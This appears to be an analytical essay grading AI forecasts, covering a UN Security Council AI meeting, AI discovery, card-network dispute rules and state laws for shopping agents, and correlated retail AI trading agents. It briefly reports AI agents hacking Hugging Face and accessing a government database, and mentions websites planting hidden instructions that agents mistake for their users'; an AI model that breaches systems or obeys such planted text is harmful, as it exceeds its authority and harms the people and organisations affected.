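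The stated purpose was also general, and neither it nor the speeches resembled an emergency response to a particular attack. France wanted to discuss how to deal with the risks that fast-developing AI poses to international peace and security, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, warned of misuse, concentration of power and loss of control, and OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for common standards for frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the Council that AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" if managed poorly, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

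The best evidence for a connection is that the fourth speaker was Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a company AI agents had hacked two months earlier. His invitation was probably not a coincidence. The Center on International Cooperation mentions agents breaching government systems as background to the meeting, but doesn't say that France called the meeting because of them. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database. That news could have affected the discussion, but it came too late to be the public reason for the meeting.

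The meeting wasn't the first of its kind either. Britain held a formal Security Council meeting on AI in July 2023 and the US held another in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). A high-level open debate on AI was then scheduled for 24 September 2025, about two weeks before Benaich published the prediction. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published the day before the debate, said South Korea's president was due to chair it, and State of AI Report's July essay confirms that it took place.

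The scorecard's justification for the partial grade is that AI risks "reached the UN Security Council", but they had already done so when Benaich made the prediction. This is the strongest objection to the grade. The 2026 meeting was the Council's first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, but it was no more of an emergency than the earlier meetings.

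The prediction should have been graded a miss. Its point was that an attack would trigger an emergency debate, and there is no evidence that an attack triggered a debate or that any debate was an emergency one. Benaich might defend the partial grade on the grounds that the essay defined only a hit and that the year's attacks brought the world closer to an emergency debate. Both points are true, but the Hugging Face attack would have been a stronger basis for that grade than a scheduled meeting.

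### A scientific discovery by AI agents

Benaich predicted that "open-ended agents make a meaningful scientific discovery end-to-end", and listed the steps as hypothesis, experiment, iteration and paper. Roughly, an open-ended agent looks for new problems and ideas on its own instead of working toward a fixed goal.

Benaich named three candidates: the company Edison Scientific, Zhejiang University's Qiushi Engine and Google's Gemini Co-Scientist. All three had reported discoveries, but he graded the prediction only partly right because "their significance was not broadly agreed". He didn't say which of the four steps each system had completed without human help. If people had designed or carried out the experiments, the prediction would also have failed the "end-to-end" requirement.

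"Meaningful" is hard to grade. A related prediction from 2024 avoided the problem by requiring a major machine learning conference or workshop to accept a paper generated by an AI scientist. Sakana AI's system, AI Scientist-v2, wrote a paper that passed review for a workshop at the ICLR conference, and the company then withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Benaich graded that prediction a hit. The paper only had to satisfy the reviewers, whether or not it was important. The 2025 prediction requires something more valuable, but it doesn't specify who decides whether a discovery is meaningful or how soon, and scientists can easily take more than a year to agree on that.

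A mathematical result from AI could have supplied the missing agreement. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). Solving a famous eighty-year-old problem is clearly meaningful, but the scorecard doesn't mention the result, even though it was verified well before the October deadline.

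Benaich can't easily object that mathematics isn't science. The 2021 edition predicted that DeepMind would release a major breakthrough "in the physical sciences", and he graded that a hit, citing three DeepMind papers "in mathematics and material science". If mathematics can help satisfy a prediction about the physical sciences, it should be eligible for one about scientific discovery in general.

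The disproof fits the other conditions less well. Erdős had supplied the question, so the model did not have to find one worth asking, and "open-ended" doesn't usually describe work on a known problem. A proof doesn't need an experiment either, although trying a construction, seeing it fail and trying another is arguably the mathematical equivalent. The disproof could reasonably count as a hit if the four steps are examples, but not if they are requirements.

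There was at least one more candidate from biology. At the Security Council meeting in September, Amodei cited a new molecular machine whose discovery Anthropic had announced, and said it might be a new gene-editing mechanism. It would take further work to show how much the discovery matters, which is the same difficulty Benaich had with the other three.

The partial grade is right on a strict reading. The mathematical disproof was important, but it didn't include every step from an original hypothesis to a paper. The systems Benaich cited were meant to handle more of those steps but achieved less. Still, he should have discussed the disproof, because it was the best evidence for a hit and omitting it makes the year look weaker for AI discovery than it was.

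### An AI film with fans and critics

The last of the five predictions was that a film "produced with significant use of AI" would win "major audience praise" and spark a backlash. Benaich cited *Thanksgiving Day*, an AI short that won the public vote at the Frame Forward film contest. The cinema chain AMC then declined to show it after a backlash.

The film met two of the three conditions. It was an AI production, and the objections were strong enough for a large cinema chain to turn it away. The praise is less certain. The film won a public vote, so voters preferred it to the other entries, but the result doesn't show how many people voted or whether they thought the film was any good. Benaich acknowledged that "broad audience acclaim remained unestablished".

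The backlash, through AMC's decision, also made it harder to find out what a wide audience thought of the film. A run in AMC's cinemas would have shown it to people who had not chosen to follow an AI film contest, and their reaction would have been much better evidence.

The grade of "partly right" is fair because there was some public approval and a clear backlash, and the prediction fell short only in degree. It would have been easier to grade if it had named a measure, such as ticket sales or a minimum audience score.

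### How far the score depends on partials

With half credit for each partial, the 2025 list scored 4.5 out of ten. It would have scored two if all five partials had counted as misses and seven if they had all counted as hits. No earlier list's score depended so much on partials. The 2024 list could have scored only between five and seven, and the 2021 list had no partials, so its score was 50% either way.

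Seven hits out of ten would have given 2025 the highest strict hit rate on record, just above 2019's 67%, instead of the lowest. The half-credit rate since 2018 would change less. Counting all five partials as misses would lower it from 57% to 54%, and counting them all as hits would raise it to 61%.

There is a good case for half credit. If predictions could only be hits or misses, the data center prediction would have received the same grade as the one about a generative game on Twitch, even though opposition to data centers spread across the country and no generative game came close to the top of the rankings. That would hide useful information from readers who want to know whether Benaich notices important trends early. The State of AI Report also publishes the strict rate next to the half-credit rate and gives a reason for each verdict, so readers who dislike half credit can use the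 strict rate or regrade those predictions themselves.

Partial grades can also make a grader stricter, because they offer an alternative to rounding up. Benaich could have called the film prediction a hit based on the public vote. In a 2025 comment quoted in *2025 state of ai report and predictions*, the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh praised the team for grading themselves "HARSHLY" and thought they could have claimed seven or eight out of ten for the 2024 list instead of five. The LessWrong reviewer agreed that they could have gotten away with claiming seven, but would have marked them down for doing so.

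The argument against half credit is that it rewards a forecaster for attaching an unlikely condition to a likely one. Suppose a prediction requires two events, one with a 90% chance of happening and the other with a 5% chance. Both will happen at most 5% of the time. But if the forecaster gets a full point for both events and half a point for either one alone, each event is worth half a point, so the average score is half of 90% plus half of 5%, or 47.5%. A forecaster who published ten predictions like this would expect to score slightly more than Benaich did in 2025, while almost never getting a whole prediction right.

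The executive order prediction comes closest to this pattern. An order against state AI laws was fairly likely after the Senate vote, but a Supreme Court ruling against it within a year was very unlikely. There is no reason to think that Benaich writes predictions this way to improve the score, and the habit would show in the strict rate if he did. But the half-credit rate gives the same credit to the film prediction, where the film probably fell a little short of wide praise, as to the executive order prediction, where the court ruling was never close.

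Changing two of the five partials, the executive order and the emergency debate, to misses would leave the 2025 list with two hits, three partials and five misses, or 35% with half credit for partials. Also changing open models from a hit to a partial would lower that to 30%, with a strict hit rate of 10%. Persuasive evidence that data centers decided a few races in November would bring the figures back to 35% and 20%.

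## Rules for consumers' AI agents: card disputes and state law

Benaich's 2025 prediction about shopping by AI agents did not come true, but two of the new predictions are about rules for such agents. One is that Visa or Mastercard "introduces a dispute rule" that settles who is liable for what agents buy. The other is that a US state requires businesses to accept cancellations and claims from consumers' agents. Lee rated both easy to grade, but Visa already had a very similar rule when Benaich published the list, so the card prediction may be harder to grade than Lee's rating suggests.

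### How a card dispute works

A card purchase usually involves five parties. The cardholder buys from a merchant. The issuer is the bank that gave the cardholder the card, and the acquirer is the bank or processor that handles card payments for the merchant. A network such as Visa or Mastercard connects the issuer with the acquirer and writes the rules they follow. A dispute sends the money back in stages:

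1. The cardholder tells the issuer what is wrong with the charge.
2. The issuer decides whether to credit the cardholder, and chooses the dispute category that fits the complaint.
3. The issuer claims the money from the acquirer through the network, and the acquirer takes it from the merchant. This reversal is a chargeback.
4. The merchant accepts the loss or sends evidence that the charge was valid.
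5. If the issuer and acquirer still disagree, the network decides under its rules.

A merchant that loses a dispute also pays a fee, according to *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide from Chargeflow, which fights chargebacks for merchants. Each dispute also counts toward the merchant's dispute rate, and the card network starts to treat the merchant as a problem when that rate gets too high. If the merchant can't pay, the acquirer takes the loss.

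The dispute category determines what the merchant has to prove. A cardholder who never approved a purchase can dispute it as fraud, which is category 10.4 at Visa and 4837 at Mastercard. A cardholder who approved the purchase but received the wrong thing can use Visa's 13.3, "Not as Described", or Mastercard's broader 4853.

A purchase that the cardholder authorized an agent to make, but didn't want, fits badly into either category. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the example of an agent that stays within all the customer's limits but books a bad flight, with a one-hour connection in which the passenger has to clear customs and recheck bags. It is hard to call the purchase unauthorized, because the customer told the agent to buy a ticket. It is also hard to say that the ticket was not as described, because the airline sold exactly the flight it advertised.

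Federal law has a similar gap because it limits a consumer's loss only if a purchase counts as unauthorized. The limit is typically $50 on a credit card and up to $500 on a debit card, and the networks' "zero liability" rules add further protection for the same purchases, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025).

For credit cards, Regulation Z treats a purchase as authorized if the buyer had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Someone who gives an agent a card and a shopping list has arguably given it that authority. Regulation E, which covers debit cards, is stricter on consumers. Under its official interpretation, a consumer who lends a card to a friend with a spending limit is liable for whatever the friend spends, even above the limit, until the consumer tells the bank to stop. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) found no guidance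 from the federal consumer finance regulator on whether an AI agent would be treated like the friend. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, also considers it uncertain how the debit card law applies to agents.

Credit card users can also dispute goods that they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. Goodwin points out that this gives people a reason to describe their disappointment as a delivery problem when they merely dislike what an agent chose.

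### Who pays for the wrong filter

The law firm FBT Gibbons describes a consumer who asks an agent for a replacement filter and gets the wrong one at double the price. Suppose the right filter costs $40, the agent pays $80 for one that doesn't fit, and the merchant owes a $20 fee if it loses a dispute. The result depends on how the agent paid and what the consumer tells the bank.

| How the agent paid | The shopper's complaint | Who bears the loss |
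|---|---|---|
| It typed in the shopper's card number | "I didn't authorize this" | The merchant, $100 |
| It was registered with the network and used a token | "I didn't authorize this" | Usually the issuer, $80, if it accepts the complaint; otherwise the shopper, $80 |
| Either way | "This is the wrong filter" | The merchant, $100, unless it proves that the order matched its listing and the shopper's instructions; then the shopper, $80 |

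A token is a substitute card number, and the network can tie the token to one agent. When a purchase uses a token and passes the network's identity checks, the issuer typically takes the loss from fraud. In an ordinary online purchase with a typed card number, the merchant takes that loss. The merchant's $100 is the $80 refund plus the fee, and the merchant might recover part of it by reselling the filter.

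The company that built the agent doesn't appear in the last column, although its product made the mistake. According to Chargeflow, no network rule makes that company liable. A merchant could try to recover the money under a contract with the company, but Goodwin notes that small merchants rarely have the bargaining power to get such terms.

American Express, by contrast, announced in April 2026 that it would protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by a registered agent's mistake. It can cover these charges itself because it issues many of its own cards as well as running the network. Visa and Mastercard don't issue cards, so to make the same promise they would have to impose the cost on an issuer, an acquirer, a merchant or an AI company, each of which would have reasons to object.

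### What Visa and Mastercard already had

*Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reported that Visa released a framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026. The rules are now in section 4.1.23 of Visa's rulebook. According to Chargeflow's summary of the 24 October 2026 edition, an agent provider must get the cardholder's consent and check their identity before storing a card. The agent may buy only within the criteria the cardholder set, and an order confirmation must remain available for at least 120 days. Visa can disqualify a provider from the program.

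Rule 4.1.23.10 matters most for the prediction because it makes the cardholder responsible for any action of the agent provider, as if the cardholder had made the payment. In the filter example, this gives the issuer a reason to reject a complaint that the purchase was unauthorized, and the shopper would then have to pay the $80.

Readers could reasonably argue that this is already a rule assigning liability for agents' purchases. The best counterargument is that it isn't a dispute rule, because it belongs to a section on agent platforms' duties, creates no dispute procedure, and doesn't specify how much weight an issuer should give it. A disputed agent purchase still goes through the ordinary dispute categories.

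TinyFish, a newsletter, also describes the cardholder's responsibility as part of the rules that Visa added in April, almost six months before the prediction. The October edition gave the section a new number but didn't introduce the rule. Benaich could easily count it as new anyway, because the October edition took effect sixteen days after he published the list. He made a similar mistake when he gave partial credit for AI risks reaching the UN Security Council, which they had already reached before.

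Mastercard has addressed AI agents more through products than through rules. FBT Gibbons found nothing about agents in Mastercard's public processing rules, and TinyFish found no category for them in Mastercard's May 2026 chargeback guide. Mastercard's Agent Pay program gives registered agents their own tokens, and its Verifiable Intent product keeps a tamper-resistant record of what the shopper authorized the agent to buy.

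*Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reported that when Fortune asked Mastercard who would be responsible for an agent's incorrect, fraudulent or unauthorized purchase, the company pointed to Verifiable Intent and didn't name anyone. A record would settle many disputes about whether an agent disobeyed its instructions. It would be much less useful for the flight with the impossible connection, because the agent had done everything the customer asked.

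### What would count as a new dispute rule

Most of the card networks' recent work on agents would not count toward the prediction. Visa's consulting arm tells banks that agent payments need new "liability frameworks", which is a reason to expect a rule, but guidance doesn't bind anyone. Pilots would count only if the networks turned them into general rules. Visa (2026) extended its Agentic Ready program to Asia Pacific and Latin America in April, but the program only helps banks prepare for agent payments.

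Technical standards are closer to what a dispute rule would need, though none of the following determines who pays. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a merchant check that an agent is genuine. In September, EMVCo, the card industry's standards body, published a draft framework for interpreting what a consumer has authorized. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that Visa and Mastercard are also working with the payments company Ant International on a shared way to identify agents.

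Tools that identify agents' purchases make a dispute rule easier to write, because a network can't apply special rules to those purchases unless it can recognize them. Visa's *Security and Trust* page describes separate transaction identifiers for purchases that agents start. Mastercard is testing a score for how likely it is that an agent started a payment.

A rule that uses the dispute process to decide who pays should count as a hit, even if it doesn't contain the word "liability". One example would be a Visa rule barring issuers from disputing a purchase as fraud when a registered agent had stayed within the cardholder's recorded limits. A rule covering only registered agents should still count, since the prediction doesn't say "all purchases". A new data field or a longer list of acceptable evidence shouldn't be enough, although either might help merchants win disputes.

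A rule that a network has announced but not yet put into force is harder to judge, and the release schedule makes this fairly likely. The networks make most of their changes in spring and fall, according to PayPal's *Fall 2026 Release* (2026). The card technology company Marqeta listed planned changes in its *26.Q4 Articles Under Development* (2026) more than two months before the fall release, and most of them took effect on 23 or 24 October. If the networks follow the same schedule in 2027, the fall changes will take effect about two weeks after the anniversary of the predictions, so a dispute rule would have to be in the spring release to be in force in time.

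"Introduces" can mean either publishing a rule or putting it into effect. It is fairer to count a final rule with a fixed starting date, but not a draft or a request for comments, because once a rule is final the network has made its decision and the banks have to start preparing. Benaich should say which meaning he intends before the summer, when his choice could start to favor one grade for the prediction over another.

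Visa publishes its rulebook, so readers can check much of this. The public edition leaves out competitive information and some security details, so Visa could have a rule that doesn't appear there. But merchants and banks would have to follow a new liability rule, so it would be hard to keep secret for long.

There is pressure for a rule. Suresh, who works on agent payments at the processor Worldpay, writes in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that who bears the loss is largely undecided. In many cases, merchants bear it by default. At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Visa has some power to require this, since it already makes providers register and could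 add a duty to pay as a condition of registration.

Some issuers limit their risk more simply, by blocking agents. JPMorgan Chase blocks those that shop with a customer's card number, although agents already use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). Stripe gets agents' purchases through with a single-use virtual card, but merchants complain that the networks class it as a commercial card, which costs them more to accept.

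Difficult disputes may stay rare for a while. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, but only for some US subscribers, who have to approve each purchase with a biometric check such as Face ID. A shopper who has just approved a specific filter and its price can hardly claim that the agent chose it alone. OpenAI plans to add spending limits and purchases approved in advance, which would make that claim plausible again. Since September, Mastercard has offered a virtual card that lets agents buy without asking each time.

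A new dispute rule by October 2027 is therefore plausible, but the networks could wait until they have seen more disputes. If they do nothing further, the prediction should be graded a miss. Benaich might consider giving partial credit for Visa's rule on cardholder responsibility or for the American Express protection, but both came before the prediction.

### What an agent can already do for a consumer

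The prediction about state law starts from the fact that consumers can use software to make contracts, but businesses generally don't have to deal with that software.

Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law under which an "electronic agent" can form a binding contract even if no person reviews what the software does. The act applies only when both sides have agreed to deal electronically, and it doesn't require a business to agree. FBT Gibbons notes that a company can still block a transaction that would be legally valid.

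Some companies object to agents. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent that shopped on Amazon for its users. JPMorgan's block is another example, although it affects payments. The predicted law might not help in either case, because it would cover cancellations and claims but not purchases. Still, a law may matter most for cancellations and claims, since businesses have much less reason to welcome an agent that cancels a subscription or asks for a refund than one that buys something.

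Online cancellation laws only partly solve this. California and several other states already require businesses that sign customers up online to let them cancel online. Arizona's *House Bill 2951* (2026) would let consumers cancel automatically renewing subscriptions by the same method they used to enroll. These laws specify which method a business must offer, but not whether software may use it. A gym could still put its cancellation button behind a test meant to keep bots out. A customer might argue that the test obstructs cancellation, but would have to win that argument in court.

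California's privacy law is a closer precedent. It lets consumers authorize someone else to ask a company to delete their data, and it requires companies to honor an opt-out signal that a browser can send automatically. So a state can make businesses act on a message from a consumer's software. But the browser signal communicates one choice and usually needs no proof of identity, while a refund claim needs an account, an order, a reason and often evidence, and the business has to know that the agent represents the customer.

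### Proposals for a right to use an agent

The closest proposal is a federal bill, S. 5051, the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it would give users of certain online platforms a "right of delegation". They could appoint an agent to make shopping decisions and manage account settings "on the same terms as a user", and the platforms couldn't simply exclude other companies' agents or favor their own. Agent providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, follow users' instructions, protect their data and avoid acting against their interests.

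A right to manage an account would probably include many cancellations, but the bill can't make the prediction come true because it isn't a state law and covers only certain platforms. It also doesn't specify when an agent can legally commit its user, so a business that receives a cancellation wouldn't know whether it could safely rely on it. For example, an agent might misunderstand a request to "cut my monthly bills" and cancel a customer's health insurance. A law that made the insurer accept the cancellation would also have to determine whether the customer could reverse it, and who would pay for treatment in the meantime.

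Warner's bill was before a Senate committee in July and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, unless the new one takes it up again. State legislators could copy parts of it, but they would need some way for businesses to verify agents, which the bill leaves to federal registration and technical standards. A simpler state law could require the agent to show the customer's permission and let the business ask the customer to confirm it.

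The arguments about the federal bill would apply to a state law too. Warner presents the bill as consumer protection, and a guaranteed right to delegate would stop platforms from reserving their customers for their own agents. The main argument against it is security. Davis Wright Tremaine asks how far compulsory access would give attackers new ways into a platform, a natural question five days after Hugging Face announced that AI agents had hacked it. A malicious website can also plant hidden instructions that an agent mistakes for its user's. A business that had to accept claims from agents would want to be able to refuse those from an agent that an attacker had taken over.

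Other lawmakers have mostly addressed different issues with AI agents. Steptoe (2026), a law firm that tracks state AI bills, lists a failed Illinois bill that would have required businesses to tell people when they might mistake a chatbot or AI agent for a human. The bill was about agents that businesses use with consumers, rather than consumers' own agents.

The European Commission went further on 11 November 2026, when it proposed the Digital Fairness Act. The act would let consumers choose whether a shopping agent asks before every purchase, some purchases or none. But Chargeflow notes that it would not force merchants to accept agents. An American state is unlikely to impose that duty within a year if even a proposed European law written specifically for consumers' agents omits it. Federal officials aren't encouraging states to act either. In September, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the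 Federal Trade Commission, said it was the wrong time for new laws on AI agents.

### When a state has passed a law

Benaich's deadline leaves time for one round of regular state legislative sessions. All fifty legislatures meet in 2027, including those of Texas and three other states that hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. Most sessions begin in January and finish by the end of June. Many legislatures stop taking new bills in February or March, so a legislator who wanted to meet the deadline would need a draft soon.

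California and New York, two large states with an interest in technology law, could each have a bill through both chambers but no law when Benaich grades the prediction. California's legislature normally finishes in mid-September in odd-numbered years, and the governor then has about a month to sign or veto the last bills, so that deadline would fall close to the date of the next State of AI Report. New York's legislature usually finishes in June, but the governor often signs bills in November or December.

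Benaich predicted that a state "passes a law", so a legislature's approval of a bill is not enough, though headlines often say the state has "passed" it at that point. A bill becomes law when the governor signs it, when it takes effect without a signature, or when legislators override a veto. In 2024, for example, California's legislature approved SB 1047, a prominent AI safety bill, but the governor vetoed it. If a bill is waiting for a signature in October 2027, Benaich should leave the prediction open instead of calling it partly right, as he did with the data center prediction just before the midterms.

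The prediction could come true before the law takes effect, because states often give businesses months or years to prepare. It could also come true despite the federal order against state AI laws, but the threat of a lawsuit could discourage some legislators.

Whether a law counts as "requiring" businesses to accept agents' requests should depend on what it makes businesses do. A law would count if it banned businesses from rejecting a request because software had sent it, but not if it merely permitted agents to send cancellations. It would still count if it let businesses check the agent's authority or refuse fraudulent requests. "Accept" should mean that the business has to process a claim, not that it has to pay, since otherwise an agent would have stronger rights than the customer it represents.

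The prediction also requires the law to cover both cancellations and claims. Cancellations are easier to cover, since a state could add a sentence about agents to an existing subscription law. Claims could include refunds, warranty repairs, insurance payouts and compensation for a delayed flight, and different laws and agencies often govern them. Benaich doesn't define "claims" or specify how many kinds of business a law would have to cover.

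A law covering only cancellations or only refund claims could fairly be graded a partial, because it would establish the new duty for one of the two purposes. A law that required only gyms to accept both would arguably be a hit, since gyms are businesses, although most readers would probably expect something broader. An ordinary online cancellation law that didn't mention agents should be a miss, even if some people used agents to cancel.

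## A stock move blamed on retail investors' AI agents

Consumers' agents can trade shares as well as shop. Benaich predicts that a US regulator or exchange will attribute an abnormal stock move to "correlated orders from retail AI agents". A hit requires all of the following:

- The move is abnormal, meaning bigger than the wider market or the company's own news would explain.
- The orders are correlated, so many accounts buy, or many sell, the same stock at about the same time.
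- The accounts belong to retail investors, people trading their own money, rather than to funds or banks.
- AI agents placed the orders.
- A US regulator or exchange publicly attributes the move to those orders.

The word "attributes" makes the prediction easier to grade, as "reports" did in the 2025 prediction about retailers. But the prediction could fail even if agents caused a wild swing in a stock, because officials would also have to notice the swing, investigate it and publish an explanation in time.

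Benaich doesn't say how large an abnormal move has to be. Economists usually count the part of a stock's return that the market's movement doesn't predict. If a stock that normally follows the market rises 9% on a day when the market gains 1%, about eight points of the rise are abnormal. US exchanges use a cruder test. They pause trading in a stock for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a band around its recent average, usually 5% either way for large companies. The choice of test probably won't matter, since officials seldom investigate ordinary moves.

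It is less clear when an order counts as coming from an agent. A customer who types "Buy $200 of Ford stock" has already made the decision. If a million people did that after reading the same post, their agents would send correlated orders, but the post would have caused the correlation. The prediction, read literally, covers this case, although a regulator would more likely blame the post.

### Brokers that let agents trade

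Public, an online broker, began rolling out agents on 31 March 2026, and Robinhood let customers connect their own agents for stock trading on 27 May, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). SoFi launched its version, Composer, in late June. Coinbase has offered a similar tool for cryptocurrencies since 11 June, but a jump in a cryptocurrency's price wouldn't count as a stock move.

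Connecting an agent took some technical skill until the end of September, when Robinhood offered ready-made ones to all of its roughly 29 million customers. In *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, Roberts (2026) explains that the customer picks a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and gives it instructions in plain English. The agent trades from its own account, and the customer can limit its trades or ask to approve each one. The customer can also set up a "Loop", which might check the market every morning and trade if certain conditions are met.

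More than 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for agents through the earlier, more technical version. Roberts also reports that agents transact on Robinhood nearly 30 million times a day. That would be about 200 transactions a day for each of those accounts, so the figure probably includes requests for data as well as trades. Neither number measures how much money the agents control, which matters more for prices.

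### How separate agents end up on the same side

Several features of Robinhood's service could push agents toward the same trades, even if the agents don't communicate. Customers choose from a short list of models, and many will probably use GPT-6 Luna because it is free until the end of the year. Customers also get free access to the same data services for a limited time. Loops that run every morning would make many agents act at about the same hour.

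Suppose that 10,000 agents each buy or sell 100 shares of one company. If they decide independently, as if by tossing coins, the purchases and sales nearly cancel out. The typical surplus on one side is only about 10,000 shares, out of a million traded. Correlation prevents this canceling. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for the part of the agents' trading that doesn't simply push a price toward its true value:

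variance of the average order = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Here N is the number of agents, σ² is the variance of one agent's orders, and ρ is the average correlation between two agents' orders. The first term shrinks as more agents join, but the second stays the same.

The effect on the price depends on market depth, the number of shares other traders will supply or absorb before the price moves. In the table, a surplus of 50,000 shares moves a small company's stock by 1%, but it takes a surplus of 5 million to move a large company's stock by the same percentage.

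| Correlation between agents | Typical majority | Surplus of shares | Move in the small stock | Move in the large stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.5% | 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| 0.04 | 60% | 200,000 | 4% | 0.04% |
| 0.24 | 75% | 490,000 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 100% | 1,000,000 | 20% | 0.2% |

A correlation of 0.04 would be hard to notice between any two agents, but it makes the typical surplus twenty times as large. Real prices don't move in strict proportion to orders, and other traders would start selling to the agents if a stock rose for no good reason. Still, the example suggests that such a move is much more likely in a small company's stock than in a very large one's. If all 150,000 of Robinhood's early agent accounts put $1,000 into one stock on the same morning, they would spend $150 million. Investors trade billions of dollars of the largest companies' shares every day, but $150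 million could overwhelm the market for a small company's stock.

### Experiments with AI traders

The correlation of 0.24 in the table comes from *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026), a pilot study in which eleven language-model agents played a minority game. In each round the players choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. The frontier agents' choices were still correlated, at 0.22 to 0.25, while the weaker agents' choices were almost independent. Volatility was 1.00 with no frontier agents, 0.89 with one and 1.60 with six, but frontier agents herded less when they made up the whole group.

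Ross and colleagues tested whether models from different companies also behave alike. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and compared the part of each response that the gap between price and value didn't explain. The correlation was stronger between more capable models, and having the same developer made no significant difference. With only 21 pairs, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, but the result is a reason to doubt that offering customers a choice between OpenAI and Anthropic models will spread out their orders much.

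Correlated trading can also steady a market. In a simulation by Ross and colleagues, the true value of a stock jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The price tracked this value more closely when more of the traders were AI agents. But the team then gave every agent a stream of comments claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. In markets with only AI agents, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline.

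Shared false information is therefore a more plausible cause of an abnormal move than a shared reaction to real news. It may not be hard to spread. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 69% of fake news items reached a trading agent's decision and 26.7% changed the trade. In such a case, a regulator might blame whoever planted the story and treat the agents as victims.

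The test closest to a real market ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 agents from four model families simulated accounts of $100,000 each to trade at live prices. Some agents worked alone, while others could read messages or notes from agents in their group. All 50 agents running on Anthropic's Opus 5.5, including ten that had no contact with the others, bought shares in the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, 46 of them on the first day. Five of the ten isolated agents bought at the same price in the same second.

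Communication made the agents in some groups invest more alike. Excluding a fund that tracks 500 large US companies, pairs of DeepSeek agents had 14% of their money in the same holdings when isolated, and 30% to 40% in groups that communicated. But in one group running on xAI's Grok, several agents read their peers' notes and avoided stocks they considered crowded. The results probably overstate how alike retail agents would be, because all the agents in the study had the same instructions, tools, starting money and morning schedule, whereas real customers differ in all of these. The study's orders were also simulated, so they couldn't move prices.

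Federal Reserve experiments covered in Ren and colleagues' survey found that AI agents herded less than people. This is compatible with what happened to TSMC, because herding in such experiments means following other people's trades. An agent that ignores everyone else can still make the same trade as thousands of others that run on the same model and read the same news. Even instructions to follow the crowd may have little effect. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) simulated agents on four models and found that a tendency to herd made those running on Qwen join the majority sooner but barely affected those on the other three models.

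Evidence on agents trading with real money comes mostly from cryptocurrencies. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,505 customer-funded accounts over 21 days of trading. They also replayed 416 real situations to several frontier models, which differed sharply in how consistently each repeated its choice. So how closely retail agents' trades correlate may depend on which model becomes popular. Ren and colleagues found no study that had measured herding in live trading by agents.

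### What investigators can see

An investigation would probably start with the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database created after the 2010 flash crash. It tracks US stock and options orders from the broker to the final trade, with precise times, and links them to accounts. Brokers also report whether each account belongs to an individual or an institution, so investigators can identify retail orders fairly easily.

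The trail's standard fields weren't designed to identify AI agents, and an agent's electronic order looks much like one a person enters on a phone. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, has asked for public comment on the trail in a concept release. A commissioner's statement on the SEC's *Speeches and Statements* page discusses the release. The SEC could use this review to add a marker for agents, but brokers probably wouldn't have it working before October 2027.

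Until then, investigators would need the brokers' records. Robinhood could list its dedicated agent accounts, and it presumably knows which model each customer chose for a ready-made agent. It would know less about agents that customers connect themselves because, according to Finder, it doesn't control, supervise or audit them. An agent that uses a customer's browser to trade from an ordinary account might be indistinguishable from the customer.

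A list of accounts could show that agents bought together, but not that they caused the price to rise. Investigators would have to compare the agents' orders with everyone else's and consider whether the same news would have moved the stock anyway. They might also want to know why the agents bought. As Ren and colleagues point out, the audit trail records what an agent ordered but not its reasons, and an agent's own explanation can be wrong. Running the agent again may not help, because language models don't reliably make the same decision from the same information.

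### How long official explanations take

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss before the close. Twelve days later, staff at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, published preliminary findings that listed possible causes without settling on one. In their final report, they traced the crash to a fund company's automated sale of futures worth about $4.1 billion and other traders' reactions to it. In 2015, US authorities also accused the British trader Navinder Sarao of contributing to the crash with fake orders.

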